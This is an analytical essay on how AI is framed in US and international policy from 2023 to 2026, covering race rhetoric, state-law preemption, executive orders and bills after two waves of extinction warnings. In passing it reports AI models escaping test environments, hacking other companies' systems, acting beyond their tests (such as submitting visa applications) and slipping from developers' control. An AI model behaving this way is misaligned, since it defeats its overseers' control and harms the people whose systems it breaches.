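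"Every major new technology brings challenges, and super intelligence is no exception," Trump said. He presented the technology as unlike anything before it but its dangers as routine. Both could be true only if such a powerful technology carried no unusual danger, and he gave no reason to expect that. If "super intelligence" is the more accurate name, that is a reason for more supervision.

### Restraining development

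People who want restraint describe an equally large change. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter warning that advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Sinha estimates that safety concerns have dominated public discussion of AI at least once a year since then.

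In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement with a stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Unlike a six-month pause, which ends on a known date whether or not the technology is safer, the ban has no end date. The statement doesn't say who would judge that a consensus existed, and researchers disagree so much about AI risk that the ban could be permanent in practice.

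Governments have also asked for restraint. Just before Trump's speech, leaders of more than 20 countries, but not the United States or China, signed a call for binding safety measures for advanced AI, warning that its development could outpace people's ability to control it.

China's absence is notable because Chinese officials had said a lot about the danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan (2026), *How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. The essay opens by calling AI the technology leading a new round of "technological revolution and industrial transformation". It then warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce systems whose goals differ from people's and that might threaten human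 survival.

Qing Yuan's warning about extinction comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, biased algorithms, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, so at least one prominent warning about extinction also covered present harms. Qing Yuan also complains that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture capital in the industry, and that certain countries use export controls to split the world's AI supply chain. The complaint about export controls is evidently a response to American limits on chip sales to China.

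China's recommendations are milder than its warnings. *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System*, a 2026 article on the *Qiushi* website, summarizes the recommendations. They include red lines that nobody may cross, AI that always stays under human control, reasonable room for industry to experiment, and freedom for each country to choose how it regulates. Cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The recommendations do not include a pause or a body with the power to stop a Chinese company from training a model.

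The American and Chinese governments both call AI a revolution and want their own companies to be free to experiment, but they disagree about whether international institutions should have a role. Chinese leaders support the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026, in which China would have great influence, while Trump rejects international control altogether. Each country's interests explain its policy at least as well as its talk of revolution does.

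### Race framing

Race framing presents AI as a contest that one country or company will win. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at the University of Cambridge, distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of running one, and of somebody winning.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do damage by itself, because it leaves less room for careful and inclusive debate about what a society wants from AI. It can also start a real race if each side speeds up in response to the other's speeches. In a real race, developers may cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict between countries rises. A winning country or company may have far too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI instead as a shared priority for the good of the world.

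Describing AI development as a race makes every rule look more harmful. A safety test that delays a new model by a month does little harm if no rival is close, but it could lose the developer its lead if a rival is a month behind. In that case, a politician who thinks the lead decides everything will want to abolish the test. This reasoning depends on how close the rival is, which people can misjudge. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the government for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles when the United States was well ahead.

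The AI rivalry is real. Zhou notes that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. American companies still make the strongest models, but their lead is small enough for a lost month to matter. It is doubtful, though, that any particular law would delay them by a month. It is also doubtful that whoever is ahead at some point stays ahead, because Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up with models that looked far ahead of them.

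### The fight over state laws

American politicians have framed AI as a race most persistently when arguing for preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, argued that the United States could not beat China if companies had to follow 50 conflicting standards.

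Much of the opposition came from people worried about particular harms. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against cloning musicians' voices, and said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, it should not block the states' laws. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Despite hearing a great deal about the race with China, almost none of them were willing to give up existing protections with nothing to replace them.

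Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump wrote on his social network that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Congress again declined to pass the ban.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which opens by describing the country as in the earliest days of a "technological revolution" and "in a race with adversaries for supremacy within it". The order states that winning requires freeing American companies from cumbersome regulation. Its leading example of excessive regulation was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which covered decisions such as hiring and lending.

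The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Although the order was written to win the AI race, the bill it requested from Congress would exempt state child safety laws from preemption, but not state laws against discrimination.

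In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state laws.

By the time of the FTC's proposal, Colorado had already scaled back its AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but it wasn't the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original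 law in 2025 after businesses objected.

Preemption has since become part of a more ordinary negotiation. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, or state purchasing.

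In November Trahan proposed turning the bill into "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law required an outside audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, Illinois could keep its rule under floor preemption but not under ordinary preemption. Trahan's version has a better chance from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Broadband Breakfast noted that, as of late November, the main attempts to override state laws had all come from the executive branch, and none was a statute.

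This record suggests that race framing influenced the president and his agencies much more than it influenced Congress. That is partly because a president can act on a belief alone, while a bill needs votes from senators who have to explain to parents and musicians why their state's law no longer applies. Another argument for preemption, unrelated to competition with China or any other country, is that complying with fifty sets of rules is costly for a small company.

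### What national strategies have in common

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found the same pattern in the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, which they examined in *Talking AI into Being* (2022). The four narratives are nearly the same. Each recalls the nation's great achievements, points to foreign competition, and presents AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive. Leaders say that this future is certain to arrive but that its shape is uncertain, then present themselves as the people to guide the nation through it.

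Countries described very different futures, which reflected their politics, economies and cultures. Governments use the story of a revolution to explain why they must act, and domestic interests determine what they do. In their speeches of 2025 and 2026, Vance, von der Leyen and Qing Yuan likewise began by calling AI a revolution and ended with policies that their own governments already favored.

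Bareis and Katzenbach also argued that the strategies help bring about the futures they describe, because governments spend heavily on them. A country that has built seven gigafactories has a reason to find uses for them, even if the original forecast was wrong. They closely read four countries' documents, which shows what leaders promised but not how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

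### Does hype matter if it is true?

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026) studies what hype does for the AI industry and sets aside whether it is scientifically accurate. It argues that the usual criticism of hype, that it is false, misses the point.

1. The AI industry leads the spread of stories that AI is transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary.
2. These stories help the industry entrench itself. Power and resources concentrate in AI companies, AI spreads quickly into many sectors, and the public loses its say over the technology's direction.
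3. This is a problem whether or not the stories describe AI correctly.
4. Teaching people to recognize exaggeration is therefore the wrong response. Critics should instead undermine the authority of the people who spread hype and build collective power to pursue other futures.

Step 1 is partly right. Company leaders do tell such stories, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist, helped write the Action Plan as a White House adviser. But journalists provided most of the interpretation of AI in the newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied. Von der Leyen and the Future of Life Institute use language close to the industry's, but she wants to depend less on American companies, and the institute wants to stop the leading ones from achieving their goals.

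*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism for step 2, in which news stories, product launches and viral posts create the attention and urgency that they seem only to report. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, claims in *Artificial Power* that technology billionaires use AI to justify breaking up government agencies, devaluing work and redirecting the energy supply. But the justification may not be what causes these changes. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, also critical of the industry, argues that AI is a series of political projects that would remain if all the hype vanished. For example, an official who wants a smaller civil service can cite the budget deficit instead.

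The fight over state AI laws is a fair test of whether hype takes away the public's say, and the result is mixed. Senators had heard AI described as a revolution and a race, but they still voted 99 to 1 against blocking state laws, so it is hard to say the public lost democratic control at that point. Trump's later decision to act without the Senate looks more like a loss of that control.

Fear, like hope, might entrench the industry. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that companies benefit from public panic because it distracts from real harms, makes many different products look like one powerful thing, and gives the companies more authority over regulation. Vance expressed a similar suspicion at the Paris summit, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The answer depends on the rule. Expensive audits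 could shut out small competitors, while a ban on superintelligence would mostly restrict the few companies rich enough to attempt it.

Step 3 is the most important and the least secure. Chowdhary and colleagues are right that an accurate claim can still deprive the public of its say. The physicists who told President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible were correct, and the government then built one in secret. But a correct and important claim can also justify haste, and even some concentration of power. In 2020 the US government paid a few companies billions of dollars to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before trials had ended. Those companies gained power and money, their products spread within months, and ordinary citizens had almost no say in the contracts. The decision showed all the signs of entrenchment, but most people would still defend it because the pandemic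 was real and the vaccines worked.

Telling justified haste from harmful entrenchment therefore requires asking whether the claims are true. This also weakens step 4, because undermining everyone who calls AI transformative would weaken more than Vance's case for deregulation. It would equally weaken the case for a ban, whose supporters want the industry to have less power. If AI agents can already break into other companies' systems, a public that has learned to dismiss such warnings is worse off.

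The case for haste covers only the measures that AI's importance calls for. American regulators hurried the Covid-19 vaccines but still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before authorizing them. A government that thinks AI is as important as steam could speed up power plants and still require safety tests for new models. Anyone who wants to drop the tests has to show that they do more harm than they prevent, and calling AI a revolution doesn't show that.

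## Two waves of alarm, in 2023 and 2026, and what governments did

Warnings that AI could end humanity have dominated the news twice, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. If public alarm leads to legislation, these two waves should have produced some. Both times the White House acted within months, mostly through orders, reports and voluntary pledges. By December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI in response to either wave.

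### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The first wave began on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking laboratories to pause. No laboratory did, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. On May 16, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman asked senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Gary Marcus, who testified with him, also wanted an agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

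Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In July seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release.

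President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, seven months after the letter. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Agencies had already been working on AI policy for months, so the film probably mattered less than the anecdote suggests.

Two days later Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain set up a state institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced a similar one inside the Commerce Department. Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London that week that AI safety also had to cover everyday harm. She asked whether it isn't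 existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his health plan.

### What the 2023 order covered

The order covered much more than extinction.

| Risk | What the order required |
|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities in the most powerful models | Developers had to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results |
| Biological weapons | Recipients of federal research money had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders |
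| Bias | Agencies had to write guidance on AI in hiring, tenant screening and public benefits, and the Justice Department had to coordinate civil rights enforcement |
| Privacy | The White House budget office had to review the personal data that agencies buy |
| Jobs | The Labor Department had to write principles for employers and report on help for displaced workers |
| Fraud and deepfakes | The Commerce Department had to recommend ways to label and detect AI-generated content |
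| Harm to patients | The health department had to set up a program to track harm from AI in medicine |

The loudest extinction warnings up to that time came a few months before the broadest federal action on AI bias, privacy and jobs. This doesn't fit well with critics' view that talk of extinction pushes present harms off the agenda. But the 2023 executive order was much stricter about some risks than others. Its main new requirement for AI companies was to report on their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any model had used at the time. On bias, privacy and jobs, it mostly gave companies guidance.

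The government placed stricter duties on itself. In March 2024 the budget office told agencies to add safeguards, such as tests for discrimination, to AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to stop using any such AI that still lacked them by December.

The alarm probably didn't make the order broad. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had chapters on discrimination and privacy. Officials who had been working on these subjects could add them to an order that the president now wanted quickly.

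### Congress, and the repeal

Congress held hearings, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates. The forums led to a proposal in May 2024 to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development, even though the process had begun amid warnings of extinction. Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills, none of which became law, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count cited in Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*.

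Biden's order therefore had no statute behind it, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House said the order's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle innovation, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*. A second order required the budget office to revise its rules on how agencies use and buy AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the change as a sharp turn from governing AI's risks to winning the race with China.

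The Biden administration had already started talking more about that race. Six days before leaving office, Harris recalled her London summit speech in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025) and praised a new order to build data centers and power plants. She called it imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI.

Some of the first wave's results lasted longer. The institute in the Commerce Department survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), much as Downs expected agencies to outlast the alarm that created them. Some binding law also followed outside Washington, though slowly.

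The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the pause letter. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and those duties took effect in August 2025.

California legislators passed a safety bill for advanced models in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the choices California had to make in implementing it.

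### The months before September 2026

The second wave is harder to date, because policy had begun to change before Coxon quit Anthropic. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before that, Bullock writes, the White House had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security and trying to override state safety laws.

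On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on advanced AI and cyber defense. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's cyber defense agency 60 days to work out how companies should release their most advanced models. The agencies were to write a secret benchmark that the NSA would use to decide which models counted as advanced. Taking part was voluntary for companies, although heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* joked that they had been "voluntold".

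Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft federal framework, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Bullock called the draft the best federal proposal yet on advanced AI but thought its override of state laws would leave the country worse off.

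The 269-page draft covered the testing of advanced models and content moderation, and would have made companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). On July 23 its sponsors introduced only the part about advanced models, as the FRONTIER Act. The step from draft to bill had taken seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The bill would have required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with lighter duties for smaller developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

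The break-in at Hugging Face happened that same July, weeks before Coxon's warning.

### September 2026 in Congress

Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic when he quit, posted his warning on September 8. Besides Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Most of the lawmakers who then called for action were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI.

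Others were unmoved. The senior Democrat who wanted such a committee to spare other members' staff also told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" on September 14. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Republicans controlled both chambers, and several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch.

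There was no shortage of proposals.

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal pressed leaders to hold a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control.
- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
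- Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

None of these had a date for a vote, and senators didn't expect them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On September 23 Senator Sanders introduced the bill he had promised, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

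Congress left to campaign without passing an AI safety law. In the Senate's last week, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about what data centers do to household electricity bills, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Members could easily explain that measure to voters, who see their electricity bills every month. It also required little of Republican leaders, who had already said they didn't want to slow AI down.

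### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 15 Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI company leaders to a meeting. By the end of the month, several chief executives had signed a White House accord on advanced AI, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate policy (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). The announcement came the week after he met the companies' leaders (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and less than three weeks after he called the danger a hoax.

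Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

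The force's formal powers look limited. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers at their first meeting and did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other failures. The force's first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The force's leaders told companies that late notification would "not be tolerated", but didn't say what the punishment would be.

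In early December the force gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If the deadline rests only on the accord, a company that misses it would be breaking a promise but not a law. Companies may still find it hard to refuse. The FTC, whose chairman is one of the force's leaders, can sue a company for deceiving the public if it breaks a public promise. Hashim and colleagues also write that, in practice, the administration already approves advanced models before release. But a future president could drop the arrangement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

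The commissioned report covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of AI models. It omits bias, privacy and jobs, all of which Biden's order covered. Some Democrats wanted a wider scope. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan addresses "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

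### Three bills after the election

Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will take over Congress in January. By December 4, three serious bills on advanced AI were circulating. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference |
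|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government staff working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast AI abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No model could come out without a license |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

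Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended behavior harms outsiders. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to stop a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI. This is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July but has not formally joined Trahan's new version.

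None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but July's FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of them for three years.

### What caused the movement

The sponsors put the incidents first in their explanations. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She doesn't mention extinction. Don Beyer cites both recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts", while Celeste Maloy, the Republican, argues only that companies should show they have done their homework. Politicians choose reasons that will persuade people, so these might not be the sponsors' actual motives.

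The dates are better evidence, and they also favor the incidents as the explanation. Trump's June order, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all came before Coxon's post. One model's hacking ability, which the NSA could test for itself, evidently moved the White House in the spring.

Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that companies and workers in California had been telling him about an existential threat "for years". In September he wrote that developers' loss of control over groups of agents was an early sign of that threat. It took the incidents as well as the warnings for him to propose a licensing bill. One senator's account is weak evidence about Congress, but it fits the sequence of events.

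Still, the September warnings led dozens of members of Congress to demand action, which the break-in at Hugging Face had not done even though Congress had known about it for weeks. This is partly because members spend August away from Washington, but it must also be partly because a researcher who says everyone may die is easier to put on television than a report about leaked passwords. Sanders's bill came 15 days after the warnings, and most of the talk of special sessions and committees also followed them. This is roughly what one would expect from Walgrave and Van Aelst's review, since news changes what politicians talk about more easily than what they enact.

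The warnings may also have made agreement harder. Trump and Johnson attacked the extinction claim, which let them avoid discussing the hacks. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to write the first rules.

The election best explains the change on state laws. The evidence about AI got worse between July and December, but worse evidence is as good an argument for one strong national law as for fifty state ones. The election changed who would control Congress. Advocates had asked for the same thing before the vote. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. They also demanded binding standards and mandatory independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. Consumer Reports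 and Common Sense Media, which mostly work on everyday harms, signed the letter alongside the Future of Life Institute.

The election also gave Democrats a reason to wait. In September many of them were already describing AI as an issue for 2027, and a detailed bill published in the last weeks of an outgoing Congress is mainly meant to get the issue onto the next Congress's agenda.

Most of the content predates both the incidents and the election. Altman proposed licensing in May 2023, and that September Blumenthal and Hawley included it in a plan for an AI law. In 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were writing a bill that built on one they had moved through committee in the previous Congress. CAISI, which the SAFE AI Act would make powerful, grew out of the institute that Harris announced in London. As Kingdon's theory would predict, years of drafting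 and lobbying had produced a stock of proposals.

The main new idea in these bills is a limit on the growth of AI abilities. It is meant to address the fear that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise it, the claim in the debate that most suggests a new era. If the language of a new era shaped any part of the bills, it was probably this limit.

### From alarm to binding rule

| | 2023 wave | 2026 wave |
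|---|---|---|
| Start | Pause letter, March 22, 2023 | Coxon's post, September 8, 2026 |
| Next major presidential action | Executive order, after 7 months | SI Force, after 26 days |
| First federal demand on AI companies | Reports on the largest models, after 10 months | Outside auditors by December 31, after 16 weeks |
| Legal force of that demand | Binding, until the repeal | Doubtful |
| Federal safety law | None | None after 3 months |

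The response to the second wave looks much faster, but that depends on the starting date. If the wave began with Mythos in April, the auditors' deadline comes almost nine months later, close to the ten months that Biden's reporting rule took. The comparison also favors 2026 because a pledge is quicker to obtain than a legally binding rule. But three months after the 2023 pause letter, the government had only held a hearing, so it is too early to call the new Congress slow.

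With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of alarm from everything else that differed between them. Biden wanted to regulate AI and Trump mostly didn't, the models of 2026 could do far more than those of 2023, and an election fell in the middle of the second wave. Isolating the effect of the warnings would take several waves of warnings without incidents and several runs of incidents without warnings. The 2023 wave comes closest to the first, since nothing like the Hugging Face attack had happened yet, and it produced an order that lasted 15 months. There is no example of the second, because by 2026 every serious incident happened in a country that had been hearing about extinction for three years. Both episodes are also famous because the alarm was loud, so studying only them misses warnings that the press ignored and laws that passed quietly. In December 2025, for example, Congress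 included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI in its annual defense bill (Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

California's law took effect in January 2026, 33 months after the pause letter, and Europe's duties for general-purpose models took effect 28 months after it. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary the power to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the new Congress passed it in its first month, those measures would apply from July 2028, 22 months after Coxon's post. Hashim and colleagues think that is far too long, given how quickly AI is improving.

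## Whether fear of catastrophe reduces public concern about present harms

Claim 4 is that attention to the grand risks crowds out the specific ones. This could happen among ordinary people, who might stop worrying about biased software once they start worrying about extinction, or among legislators and agencies, who have limited time and money. Researchers have tested the claim mostly on ordinary people, and so far the evidence is against it. People who read warnings of extinction become more worried about extinction and stay just as worried about bias, misinformation and jobs. One large weakness of this evidence is that researchers nearly always name a risk before asking about it, and someone who hasn't thought about biased software for months will remember it when asked about it.

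### The distraction hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument is the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", published in June 2023, weeks after the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The editors compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also thought it pushed countries to race to build AI and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

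Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, in January 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail, and the crew of seven died. Under this rule, people can dismiss the risk of extinction only if they are nearly certain it won't happen, and Price, a philosopher, thought the editors couldn't possibly have the expertise to be that certain. Taken too far, the rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster, but Price answered that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

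This is a good argument for paying attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so takes no attention from other problems, and Price accepted that time and money are finite. If Price is right that extinction deserves concern, and the editors are right that people who worry about it stop worrying about bias, then the distraction is real but may still be worth accepting. Price answered that governments need to regulate both kinds of risk anyway, so people who work on only one of them waste effort.

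Swoboda and colleagues restated the argument of the editorial and similar articles as two premises.

1. Talk of extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy discussions and want self-regulation, a debate about the future, and proposals about future AI.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Each of the four effects in premise 1 is open to doubt. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it both excited investors and worried safety researchers. Some warnings, such as that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, also give investors little to be excited about, because they don't describe an all-powerful machine.

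Executives were prominent in 2023, but academics, politicians, philanthropists and civil society groups also signed the statement on extinction, and many of them had no stake in the industry. Not every executive asked for self-regulation, either. Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency that May. A skeptic could reply that large companies sometimes ask for rules they expect to help write.

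If companies tried to steer journalists toward future risks, they had little success. Only 7.2% of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected from 27 countries mentioned existential risk. The first wave of warnings of catastrophe led to an executive order that also covered bias, privacy and jobs.

Premise 2 has a different problem. Even if all four effects occurred, they would distract people only if concern is limited, so that worrying about one danger reduces worry about another. Psychologists and communication scholars have tested whether this happens with dangers other than AI.

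### Losing share and losing volume

Crowding out can mean that a topic gets a smaller share of attention or that it gets less attention overall. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a month, 20 of them about bias. Then extinction becomes big news, and the next month the paper publishes 300 articles about AI, 30 of them about bias. Bias has been crowded out in the first sense, because it has fallen from 20% of the coverage to 10%, but not in the second, because the number of articles about it has risen by half.

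The number of articles about bias falls only if bias's share of coverage shrinks by a larger factor than total coverage grows. For example, if coverage triples from 100 articles to 300, the number about bias falls below the original 20 only if its share drops from 20% to less than 6.7%.

Whether the number or the share of articles about bias matters more depends on how people read. Someone who reads everything the paper publishes about AI would see ten more articles about bias after the surge. Someone who reads five articles about AI a month, however many the paper publishes, would on average go from one about bias each month to one every two months.

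Survey questions also differ in whether they measure the volume of concern or its share. When a pollster asks people separately how concerned they are about bias and about extinction, they can answer "very" both times, so the answers measure volume. When a pollster asks which of the two worries people more, one can gain only if the other loses, so the answers measure share. If bias loses volume, fewer people care about it, but if it loses only share, the same people may care as much as before and simply want to deal with something else first.

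### The finite pool of worry

Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a strict version of crowding out in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992). Zhu argued that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, because the public can attend to only so many issues at once and any issue that gains attention takes it from others. Zhu tested this with three issues that competed for Americans' attention in the early 1990s: the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit. The results supported the theory.

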